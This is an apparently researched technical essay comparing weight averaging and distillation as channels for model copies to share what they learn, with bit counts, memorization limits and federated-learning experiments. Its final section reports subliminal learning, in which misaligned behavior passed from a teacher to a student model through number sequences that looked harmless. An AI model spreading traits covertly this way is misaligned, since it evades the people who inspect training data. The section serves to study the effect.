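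Finzi and colleagues have proposed a theory of information that accounts for how much computation is required. They give the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned to play chess at a superhuman level using only the rules and games against itself. The rules and the learning procedure fit into a short program, so by the usual measures the trained network contains almost no information beyond that program, even though the network is more useful to someone who wants to play chess.

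Their definition starts with a time limit T. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, it picks the program P that minimizes:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average surprise that remains when the program predicts the data. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this much computing time can find. The remaining surprise is its time-bounded entropy, which covers whatever still looks random.

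Suppose a secure random number generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines everything. But an observer without the seed or the time to search for it can't distinguish the output from coin flips, so the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. Finzi and colleagues prove that computation can create time-bounded information in this way if secure generators exist, as cryptographers generally believe.

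They also found cases where computation creates structure. They trained language models to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 cells, each either on or off. Three rules that are equally short to write down gave different results. The models learned rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. On rule 54, the models kept improving as training went on, which indicates high epiplexity.

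Under the theory, how much of a gradient is new to a copy depends on the copy's data and computing time. If the copy has the text and enough time to run backpropagation, a short program can produce the gradient exactly, so the gradient adds almost no information. If it has less time, there may be no short program that finishes in time, and much of the gradient can be new to it. Hinton's critics and defenders can therefore both be right about the same message if they assume different amounts of computing time.

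This still doesn't mean the gradient contains a trillion bits of useful information. The output of the random number generator is unpredictable but not useful, and Finzi and colleagues say that even high epiplexity doesn't guarantee help with a particular task. They also measured datasets, not gradients. The compression experiments are more direct evidence, because their copies recomputed nothing and still learned well from a small part of the payload. In Covenant-72B, 0.22 bits per weight were enough to send the computed result, compared with a ceiling of 0.003 bits per weight for the text. Each copy received 75 times as many bits as the text would have required, but avoided up to 95% of the computing.

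A teacher's answers can also contain the results of computation already done. For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97. The factors follow from the number, so in Shannon's sense they give no new information to an observer with unlimited time, but most people would need a while to find them and only seconds to check them. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from the AIME, an American math competition, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which is at most 10 bits. A comparison that includes the computation behind a gradient should also include the computation behind those 10 bits.

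## Putting both channels in the same units

In the Covenant-72B run, one copy's update sums up 11.8 million tokens of training and takes up 2.33 trillion bits before compression. A hard target from the same vocabulary covers one token and takes up 18 bits. Averaging therefore transfers about 130 billion times as many bits per update as distillation does per hard target, but this ratio doesn't adjust for the number of tokens each one covers.

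### One update against one token

A fairer comparison divides the update by the amount of text behind it:

bits per token = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ tokens trained on between exchanges

The table puts both channels in the same units for one round of the run that Lidin and colleagues describe. The distillation calculation assumes a student that shares the teacher's vocabulary, already has the text so far, and gets one token sampled from the teacher at each position.

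| What to count | Averaging | Distillation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits in one message | 2.33 trillion | 18 | 130 billion |
| Bits per token of training | 197,000 | 18 | 11,000 |
| Bits per token after compression | 1,350 | 3 | 450 |
| New information per token, at most | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1 |

In the second row, dividing by 11.8 million is enough to remove most of the original ratio. The third row shows both messages after compression. The update takes 0.22 bits per weight, and the teacher's token takes about 3 bits when encoded using the student's predictions. The last row follows from the data-processing argument that a copy can't learn more from an update than from the text that produced it.

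Three bits per token is a reasonable estimate. Sarfi and colleagues trained models with 2 billion weights to final losses of 2.34 to 2.37, or about 3.4 bits per token if the loss is in natural-log units. A 72-billion-weight model should predict better than that, although Covenant-72B's large vocabulary makes each token longer and therefore harder to predict. A different estimate would change both entries in the last row equally and leave the ratio at 1.

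That ratio compares two upper limits, so the true ratio could be higher or lower. Copies that read similar text learn less than 3 bits per token from each other, and some of the information in a teacher's token reflects only a random choice of wording.

The payload per token also depends on choices that have little to do with knowledge. Covenant-72B's copies would have sent 197,000 bits per token if they had exchanged uncompressed updates every 30 steps, and 5.9 million if they had done so after every step. Model size matters as much. In the SparseLoCo run with 512 million weights, each copy sent 138 million bits after training on 7.9 million tokens, or 17.5 bits per token. Identifying a token from that model's vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, so for a model of that size, compressed averaging takes about as many bits per token as sending the text.

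Distillation with soft targets can send more bits per token than gradient averaging. A full list of 262,208 probabilities at 16 bits each takes 4.2 million bits per token, 21 times as much as Covenant-72B's uncompressed update. A hidden vector from a teacher as wide as Covenant-72B has 8,192 numbers and takes 131,000 bits, about two-thirds as much as the uncompressed update. The 12 sampled tokens that worked well for Anshumann and colleagues would take about 300 bits with this vocabulary, compared with 1,350 for the compressed update.

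Some evidence suggests that the useful part of an update grows with the amount of text used to compute it. Sarfi and colleagues trained eight copies and got the lowest loss by sending about 3% of the entries when the copies averaged every 15 steps, and 12.5% to 25% when they averaged every 50. The rounds were 3.3 times longer and the best message was at least four times larger, so the number of entries worth sending per token stayed roughly constant. Sarfi and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a longer round passes on information from more examples. However, they tested only a few message sizes, and the unsent remainder resembles momentum, which makes the result harder to interpret.

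### Pooling and teaching

Hinton's comparison mixes two tasks. One is pooling, in which learners who recently knew the same things catch up on what the others have learned since, as when two colleagues tell each other what they read that morning. The other is teaching, in which a student starts with little or nothing and has to learn most of what the teacher knows, as a child does at school.

Gradient averaging pools the updates from copies of a model. Covenant-72B's copies had identical weights 20 minutes before averaging, so each needs only the changes made since then. A student with random weights would gain little from an update meant for a trained model.

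A blank machine that can run the same architecture doesn't need teaching, because it can load the finished weights. For Covenant-72B, the file is 1.16 trillion bits (145 gigabytes) at 16 bits per weight. Distillation has no equivalent, and this is probably the strongest form of Hinton's argument that a digital model has to learn something only once, after which any number of machines can have it. But each machine needs the full file only once, when it joins, so the file's size doesn't measure how much the copies learn from each other every time they share.

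### How much a weight can store

Teaching a blank student by distillation requires enough examples to supply everything it should end up knowing. Measurements of how much a network can store give a rough minimum for the number of examples.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies. Each gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program picked the details at random, so the number of bits is easy to calculate. With 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two possible pronouns, a biography contains:

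log₂ (67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 48 bits

The place of work adds no information because the employer determines it. Excluding names, a model that stored two million of these biographies perfectly would hold about 95 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a limit of about 2 bits per weight across many model sizes and designs. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits each didn't reduce it, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7. The models could also answer questions about the stored facts, not just repeat the original sentences. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

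Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure from random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no string helped to predict another. They measured how many bits it took to encode the strings using the trained model's predictions, and counted the reduction from the original size as memory. As they added strings, the total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.9 million weights leveled off at 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not add to memory.

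*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. The limit varies, however. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), tiny transformers that memorized random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per weight. Both kinds of measurement also depend on how well training worked, so a better training procedure might store more.

At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits. Hinton's figure of a trillion bits is therefore about right for the total knowledge stored in such a model. The figure fits loading a finished model onto a new machine much better than it fits a single exchange between copies.

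### How many tokens teaching takes

The table uses these limits to estimate how much text a student the size of Covenant-72B would need to fill its weights, if it kept every bit it received.

| | At 2 bits per weight | At 3.6 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Total storage | 145 billion bits | 262 billion bits |
| Tokens needed at 18 bits each | 8 billion | 15 billion |
| Tokens needed at 3 bits each | 48 billion | 87 billion |

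The row for 3 bits is more realistic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that, with a vocabulary of about 100,000, a token carries about 16 bits of information for a completely untrained model, 11 bits once the model has learned token frequencies, and about 3 bits for most of training.

Covenant-72B trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, 13 to 23 times the minimum at 3 bits per token. Isolated facts can require far more repetition than that. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per weight, and with 100 exposures they reached only 1 bit per weight. Their sample biography is 54 words long, so a model would read 54,000 words to store 48 bits, or less than a thousandth of a bit per word. Ordinary text is easier to learn from because its facts are connected, but a student still doesn't retain all the information in each token.

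Better targets reduce the number of tokens but don't bring it close to the minimum. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teachers' full probabilities, without the real next tokens. Busbridge and colleagues compared them with models that learned from text alone, whose loss follows this law:

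L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The law for distillation has a similar form, but it starts from the teacher's loss instead of E and adds a term that shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more tokens. The student improves gradually, so no number of tokens makes the transfer complete.

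Many of their students trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a common reference point. For a student with 72.7 billion weights, that would be almost 1.5 trillion tokens, or 17 to 30 times the minimum. Full probabilities have a payload thousands of times larger than a single token's, but students still need to train on them for a very long time.

Distillation did better than ordinary training when the student had a limited number of tokens, but ordinary training caught up when there was enough text. Larger students needed more text before it caught up. Distillation saved computation only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. Training a teacher for just one student was always worse than spending the same computation on the student directly.

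A better teacher could even produce a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap, and they found that it depends on how well each model can learn, not just on its size. As teachers improved, their probabilities became harder for students to imitate, and eventually this outweighed the benefit, so the best teacher for a given student depends on how much that student can learn. A soft target from the better teacher can have the same payload as one from the weaker teacher and still be less useful.

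### What averaging saves

The two channels require very different amounts of computation, so equal information per token doesn't make them equally good for pooling. A network needs about two operations per weight to process a token, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to compute the gradient. Training on a token therefore takes about six operations per weight, while adding another copy's update takes one per weight, however many tokens were used to compute that update. Busbridge and colleagues warn that these rules are inaccurate for small models with long inputs, but the rules are good enough here.

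The next table shows what it would take for one Covenant-72B copy to catch up on another copy's round.

| Method | Operations | Bits received after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Add the other copy's update | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | 15.9 billion |
| Train on the other copy's text | 5.1 × 10¹⁸ | 35 million |
| Train on the other copy's answers | 6.9 × 10¹⁸ | 35 million |

Adding the update takes about 71 million times fewer operations than training on the text. The number of weights cancels out, so this ratio is 6 times the number of tokens in the round. The update is 450 times larger than the compressed text, but each bit saves about 320 million operations. Distillation takes the most operations because the other copy also has to produce its answers, at 2 operations per weight per token. If both copies have access to the original text, there is little reason to distill one into the other.

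The 71 million counts only the additions. Copies also have to choose which entries to send, encode them and decode the ones they receive. Even if all this took 100 operations per weight, retraining would still take about 700,000 times as much computation as adding the update. The saving in time is smaller because the network is slow compared with the chips. A 70-second exchange replaced 380 minutes of training, which is about 330 times as long.

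These ratios don't measure the overall gain in learning speed, because every copy still has to process its own text. Twenty copies can process at most 20 times as much text as one in the same time, or about 19 times as much once the 70-second exchanges are counted. A thousand copies could process at most a thousand times as much, so a gain of Hinton's "billions of times" would require billions of copies.

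Averaging can also lose some of the benefit of the extra text. A single copy that worked through all 20 copies' text would take 600 training steps, whereas each copy in the group takes 30 and then averages the results. Sarfi and colleagues measured how the loss changed with the number of copies, using a model with 512 million weights and 50 steps between averages:

| Copies | Gradient averaging at every step | DiLoCo | SparseLoCo, best setting |
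|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.69 | 2.81 | 2.78 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 2.87 | 2.80 |
| 32 | 2.69 | 2.93 | 2.88 |

The penalty may be smaller for larger models. With 2 billion weights, 16 copies and the same 50 steps, SparseLoCo's loss was 2.36, compared with 2.34 for gradient averaging.

### Whether bit counts predict learning

The bit counts would be more useful if they predicted how much a model learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative tried a check of this kind on GPT-4, assuming about a trillion weights, roughly 30 bits per weight and 10 trillion training tokens. This gives 3 bits of capacity per token, the same as the estimated information in a token late in training. The Initiative called the match surprisingly close and guessed that inefficient learning and inefficient storage roughly cancel out.

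The match depends on counting every bit used to represent a weight, although the experiments above found that each weight stores only 2 to 3.6 bits. It also depends on the model. In the study of memorization, Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-weight model from Meta's Llama 3 family, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The table repeats the check for three models.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Capacity per token at 32 bits per weight | Capacity per token at 2 to 3.6 bits per weight |
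|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 3.2 bits | 0.2 to 0.36 bits |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.1 bits | 0.13 to 0.24 bits |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.017 bits | 0.001 to 0.002 bits |

The smaller Llama model can store less than a thousandth of the bits of surprise in its training text. Developers keep training small models for this long because it still improves them, so most of those bits must either be useless to the model or refine knowledge it already has. Three bits per token is still a valid upper limit, but it is a poor estimate of how much a model keeps.

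Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because it works well with very little information. The Initiative estimates that a model learning to reason gets less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens it generates, since each long attempt is judged only once, at the end. That is 30,000 times less than 3 bits per token, but only about 10 to 20 times less than what the small Llama model could store.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reinforcement learning gave the model fewer bits than imitation but led to higher accuracy. Morris and colleagues used the same 7,500 math problems for both methods. In reinforcement learning, the model made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes. The resulting 12 right-or-wrong grades per problem carry at most 12 bits, or at most 90,000 bits across all the problems. A written solution of 100 tokens contains about 300 bits at 3 bits per token. With 120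 trainable parameters, the model reached 95% accuracy through reinforcement learning and 84% through imitation.

Unlike a single written solution, repeated attempts help separate the useful bits from the rest. Features that lead to right answers keep getting rewarded, and the effects of irrelevant ones tend to cancel out.

The size of the payload predicts learning even less well. On six math tests, most of them harder, a Qwen model with 7.6 billion weights scored an average of 40.3 before reinforcement learning. Training all its weights raised the average to 55.2, and training only 196 numbers raised it to 53.2. At 16 bits each, those 196 numbers take up about 3,100 bits, compared with 122 billion for all the weights. The smaller update therefore provides 87% of the improvement with one 39-millionth as many bits.

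More bits can also make learning worse. In another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the models saw each useful fact 100 times, but seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk. The models read eight times as much text as they would have without the junk, and the useful knowledge they could store fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Starting the useful text with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to about twofold. The token added almost no information about the facts, but it helped the models learn which text to remember.

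Bit counts limit what any training method can teach a model. The 90,000 bits of verdicts in the math experiment were enough to improve a trained model, but they couldn't have taught an untrained one English, let alone supplied the 145 billion bits that Covenant-72B's weights could store. What the receiver already knows matters just as much when copies of a model pool what they have learned. If the copies already agree on almost everything, a long message may add little, though even a short one can be very valuable.

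The Initiative's essay suggests that a shortage of bits limits a model's breadth of learning more than its performance on the tasks it trains on. Reinforcement learning could then make a model an expert in mathematics without improving its knowledge of fashion or Chinese history, whereas training on a wide range of text does improve such knowledge. The experiments with tiny updates fit this idea but can't confirm it, because they tested only mathematics.

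## Experiments that run both channels

Federated learning offers the most direct tests of the two channels, because its engineers have to choose between them. When phones or hospitals train models on private data, engineers can either average the models' weights or train the models to imitate each other's predictions. The second method is called federated distillation.

### Predictions in place of weights

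Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning*, gave each of up to ten simulated devices 2,000 MNIST images, then removed nearly all the examples of three digits from each device. The devices shared what they had learned in 16 rounds. For each digit, a device averaged its output probabilities over all its images of that digit, then uploaded the resulting ten lists of ten numbers. It then trained to match the other devices' averages as well as its own labels.

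With distillation, each device exchanged 102,400 bits over the whole run, counting uploads and downloads. Averaging the weights took 1.23 billion bits, or 12,000 times as many. With ten devices, weight averaging reached 90.6% accuracy and distillation reached 75.2%.

The number of bits uploaded per example helps explain the gap. A device processed 16,000 examples between exchanges, including repeats, so it uploaded 2,400 bits per example when it sent weights and 0.2 bits when it sent predictions. An average over all the 4s can show that 4s tend to look like 9s, but it contains nothing about any particular 4. Jeong and colleagues narrowed the gap to 86.4% against 92.6% by also giving each device a small network that generated the missing digits. Downloading that network raised the total for distillation to 48 million bits, so most of the traffic was weights again.

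In *Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation*, Sattler, Marban and colleagues (2020) had devices send a prediction for each image instead. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 20 devices. In each round, the participating devices labeled the same 80,000 public photographs from another dataset, a server combined the labels, and the devices trained on the combined labels. The table gives the average upload needed to reach a fixed accuracy with a network of 15 million weights.

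| How the devices' data differed | Target accuracy | Weights | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 80% | 671 MB | 32 MB | 0.47 MB |
| Moderately | 78% | 1,281 MB | 29 MB | 0.37 MB |
| Greatly | 48% | 2,929 MB | 26 MB | 0.35 MB |

The savings come from smaller messages. In the first row, the totals work out to 11 exchanges of weights and 10 of soft targets, so both methods needed about the same number of rounds. A hard target for ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, and Sattler and colleagues cut this further by sending only labels that had changed since the previous round. In a separate test with 51,200 public images, hard targets even gave better accuracy than soft ones after the same number of rounds. The saving in the last row is less impressive than it looks because 48% is a low target.

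### The cost of shared questions

Unlike weight averaging, which needs matching networks, this kind of distillation needs matching inputs, because a prediction is of little use unless the receiver knows which image it refers to.

Sattler and colleagues left the download of the public images out of their totals, reasoning that devices could store them long before training. Even at CIFAR-10's resolution of 32 by 32 pixels, 80,000 uncompressed images take up about 246 MB. Including that download in the first row of the table, counting both directions, would reduce the advantage of hard targets over weights from about 1,900-fold to about fivefold. A device that already has the images, or uses them for many tasks, keeps most of the 1,900-fold advantage.

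The devices also have to do more computation. In the version with hard targets in both directions, each participating device starts from random weights in every round and learns from the server's labels before training on its own data. A device that receives averaged weights can start training on its own data immediately.

Averaging predictions on public images can work poorly when the learners know different things. Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Trust?*, trained 20 devices on CIFAR-10 and let each one see only some of the classes. A device that has seen only cats and trucks still labels the public pictures of frogs, and its guesses go into the average. With two classes per device, plain averaging of predictions gave 21.7% accuracy. Giving more weight to devices whose outputs looked typical of their own training data raised this to 39.5%. With nine classes per device, plain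 averaging reached 75.4%, close to the 80.8% of a reference model that saw all the classes.

Kovalchuk and colleagues also compared distillation's traffic with that of SCAFFOLD, a federated method that shares weights and corrects for differences between devices' data. On Yahoo Answers, where the task is to sort questions into ten topics, distillation sent 2 MB per device and SCAFFOLD sent 172 MB. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 50 MB and 468 MB. The researchers describe the two methods as broadly similar in accuracy, but their text is inconsistent about whether SCAFFOLD did better when the devices' data were more alike or less alike.

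The advantage fell from 86-fold to ninefold mainly because a soft target has one number per class and the devices labeled more images. The advantage disappears with enough classes and a small enough model. *Optimized Federated Knowledge Distillation with Distributed Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports this for EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where the predictions took more bits than the model. Some methods reduce communication in only one direction. In *FedEMA-Distill* (2026), each device uploads less than half a megabyte of predictions per round but still downloads the full model.

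### Votes against averages

*TallyTrain* (Achanta and Reed, 2026) provides the most informative comparison. Its learners share only their most likely class for each public example, and the tally of votes serves as a soft target. If seven of ten learners vote "cat" and three vote "dog", all ten learners train toward probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The paper tests ten learners on CIFAR-10, with the data divided unevenly among them.

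| Method | Data sent per learner | Accuracy late in training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 47.8% | 48.5% |
| Votes only | 0.39 MB | 65.0% | not given |
| Weight averaging every 200 rounds | 1,342 MB | 54.6% | 77.0% |
| Weight averaging every 50 rounds | 5,367 MB | 60.5% | 79.6% |
| Votes, plus averaging every 200 rounds | 1,253 MB | 71.9% | 77.7% |

By late accuracy, votes alone beat both versions of averaging. Achanta and Reed conclude that votes alone fall about 15 points short, but they compare the late accuracy of votes with the peak accuracy of averaging. The two measures differ because the learners improve sharply when they average and then drift apart as they return to their own uneven data. Averaging would be the better choice if training could stop right after an average, but votes would be better if every learner had to work well all the time.

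Much of the improvement from 47.8% to 65.0% could come from the true labels of 2,000 public images, which the voting learners also trained on, rather than from the votes. A control experiment on CIFAR-100 supports this explanation. Learners that used the public labels but ignored each other scored 32.0%. Adding votes raised the score by about one point, to 33.2%, and adding soft targets lowered it to 31.8%. Achanta and Reed think soft targets did worse because poorly trained learners are often confident and wrong, and a vote limits how much each learner can distort the result.

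Adding more public data did not make votes as accurate as averaging at its peak. Accuracy leveled off at about 67.5% with images like those in the test and stayed near 48% with unrelated images. Achanta and Reed believe that averaging transfers internal features that labels cannot. Their results fit this explanation, but the experiments didn't measure the features.

They ran the same comparison on language, using eight learners with 5.8 million weights each and a vocabulary of 2,048. Each learner had a separate part of a small collection of Wikipedia articles.

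| Method | Data sent per learner | Next tokens predicted correctly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 0.31 GB | 15.5% | 10,087 |
| Soft targets only | 1,268 GB | 15.8% | 3,622 |
| Weight averaging every 200 rounds | 2.45 GB | 21.5% | 408 |
| Votes, plus averaging every 200 rounds | 2.60 GB | 23.0% | 403 |
| Weight averaging every round | 491 GB | 29.2% | 81 |

Averaging in every round clearly performed best on this task. It did far better than soft targets while sending less than half as much data. The perplexities for distillation are so high because training broke down partway through. At around round 450, perplexity was 127 with votes and 113 with soft targets, but the learners then began to reinforce each other's mistakes on rare words. If training had stopped early, distillation would still have done worse than frequent averaging, but by a much smaller margin.

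Voting for the most likely token probably made this worse, because it discards rare words just as top-*k* targets do. But that can't fully explain the failure, since soft targets failed too.

### Imitating each other from the start

In codistillation, learners imitate each other while they train, without a finished teacher. Each learner treats the average output of the others as its teacher and adds a penalty for disagreeing with it. Jeong and colleagues trace the method to a 2018 paper by Anil, Hinton and others, so Hinton has also worked on this way of sharing.

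Distillation requires both models' outputs for the same example at the same time. Jeong and colleagues point out that the models must therefore either send predictions for every training example or send each other their weights from time to time, so that each receiver can compute the predictions itself. Sending weights takes as many bits as weight averaging, but the models learn by imitation. The student also has to run the teacher's network on every example, which takes more computation than averaging the weights.

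Sending a model's weights can still deliver soft targets in fewer bits than sending the probabilities themselves. At equal precision, the weights of a model like Covenant-72B take up as much space as the full probabilities for about 277,000 tokens. Each Covenant-72B copy trained on over 40 times that many tokens per round.

*Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) classifies federated distillation as a form of codistillation. By that definition, the Wikipedia experiment is a recent but very small test of codistillation with language models. The image networks in these comparisons had at most 23 million weights, and no experiment had more than 20 learners.

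At a larger scale, the gap in bytes between averaging and hard targets would widen, because only the payload of averaging grows with the model. It is hard to predict whether the gap in accuracy would widen or narrow. In a task with ten classes, a label contains much of the information a learner needs about an image, but a single token of text contains much less of what a language model has learned. The breakdown on rare words suggests that this difference matters.

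### A teacher that grades each token

Researchers have tested distillation on much larger language models, but they have mostly compared it with reinforcement learning or ordinary imitation, not with averaging. On-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and the teacher scores it, has the largest reported savings.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the procedure:

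1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, choosing its own tokens.
2. The teacher reads the answer and returns the log-probability it would have given to each token.
3. The training program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The difference is the reward for that token.
4. The student becomes more likely to choose tokens with high rewards and less likely to choose tokens with low ones.

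If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is log₂(0.05/0.5), or −3.3 bits. The average penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the two models' roles reversed, so it is weighted by the student's probabilities. The teacher returns one number per token. At 16 bits, that is about the same payload as a hard target, but it applies to a token the student generated, following the student's own earlier output.

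One example in the post is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treats the question as arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher gives its largest penalties to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. It doesn't penalize the final answer, because that follows predictably from the earlier tokens. A single grade for the whole attempt wouldn't show where the mistake began.

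To measure the benefit, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on math by reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The student reached its teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for the original training, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. It only had to copy a good strategy that reinforcement learning had found by searching. The saving doesn't account for the computation used to train the teacher.

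Also in the post, on-policy distillation took about 77,000 prompts to raise the same base model's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 60% to 70%. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that ordinary imitation would have needed 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation. This estimate is less certain than the previous one because the lab got the 2 million by extending a trend. In the Qwen team's own figures, which don't rely on extrapolation, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours of chip time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours.

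The student and teacher in the matched test started from the same weights, so anyone with the file containing the teacher's LoRA correction could have added it directly to the student. This would have been even faster because it requires no training. Distillation is more useful when the student differs from the teacher or has learned something of its own that it should keep. In another experiment, the lab trained Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with chat data. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used an earlier version of the model as the teacher, and the scores rose to 41% and 83%. Restoring the old weights would have recovered the instruction following but erased the company knowledge.

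The teacher's advantage can also come from its prompt instead of its weights. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher has the worked solution in its prompt. In a test with a model of 4 billion weights, this method matched reinforcement learning while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens. The gains were small. Across four math tests, the model with 8 billion weights averaged 52.2, compared with 51.3 for reinforcement learning and 50.0 before either kind of training. With 1.7 billion weights, the method did slightly worse than reinforcement learning, perhaps because a small model can't make good use of the solution.

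### Strong teachers that teach nothing

A higher-scoring teacher doesn't always help. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a student with 1.5 billion weights using two teachers that were about equally good at math. With the first teacher, which was the student's own model after further reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. It didn't improve with the second, a model from the same family with 7 billion weights and slightly better scores.

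Li and colleagues then reversed the first pairing, so that the improved model learned from its own earlier version. It lost everything reinforcement learning had added. When the 7-billion-weight model was the teacher instead, the student fell back to almost the same level, even though this teacher scored higher than the student. They conclude that the two models from the original family had learned much the same thing from the same data, so the student could learn little new from the larger one. The teacher's message had the same payload in every case, but how much the student gained depended on whether the message contained something the student lacked and could use.

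Longer answers give the student more graded tokens, but the later grades are less reliable because the teacher grades less accurately as the text moves further from what it would have written. Li and colleagues tested this by letting the teacher take over partway through a student's answer. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than when the student continued. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best with answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 or more.

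These results apply to models that have already had extensive training. Thinking Machines Lab says that pretraining is very difficult to distill, partly because each network's parameter space is somewhat unique. On-policy distillation is also poorly suited to an untrained student, because the teacher can score only the student's own outputs, which would be nonsense. Li and colleagues found that even a pretrained student did better if it was first trained to imitate 200,000 of the teacher's answers.

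### Traits hidden in numbers

Sometimes a student learns something that doesn't appear in the teacher's answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behavior also transferred, even though the training data looked harmless. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that the effect is most consistent in that case.

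Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain it. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher then changes its weights by a small amount Δ. J is a table that lists how much each output on some input would change if each weight went up slightly. For a student that learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the proof goes roughly like this:

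1. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ.
2. One small training step of size η changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ.
3. To see whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results: Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖².

The last quantity is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The student's weights therefore move toward the teacher's in such a step, or at least not away from them, whatever the input was about. If the teacher's change came from a training step that made it prefer owls, the student's step pushes in that direction too. VentureBeat's *Subliminal Learning* quotes the researchers' summary that the student's parameters "are pulled toward the parameters of the teacher".

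A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why the starting point matters. It answers a question about numbers with *a* + *b* and a question about owls with *b*. The shared starting weights are (0, 0), and the teacher then learns to like owls, which changes its weights to (0, 1). Its answer to the number question changes from 0 to 1 as a side effect. Two students now train on that one answer:

| Student | Weights before | Weights after | Answer about owls |
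|---|---|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | rises from 0 to 0.5 |
| Different start | (2, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | falls from 0 to −0.5 |

Both students receive the same message and learn to answer the number question correctly. One also picks up half of the teacher's liking for owls, while the other moves away from it. What an example teaches therefore depends on what the teacher and student already share, so it can't be determined from the payload alone.

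Subliminal learning stays within the limit on how much information an answer can carry. A three-digit number can carry almost 10 bits, so 10,000 training examples with one such number each could carry nearly 100,000 bits. Picking out one favorite from a hundred animals takes fewer than 7 bits. The surprising part is that a student can extract those bits from numbers that seem unrelated to animals.

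The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on MNIST. The student learned only from extra outputs that didn't stand for any digit, but it picked up some of the teacher's ability to recognize digits. The student's training gradient was weakly aligned with the gradient that would improve digit recognition, and this alignment lasted throughout training and helped cause the improvement.

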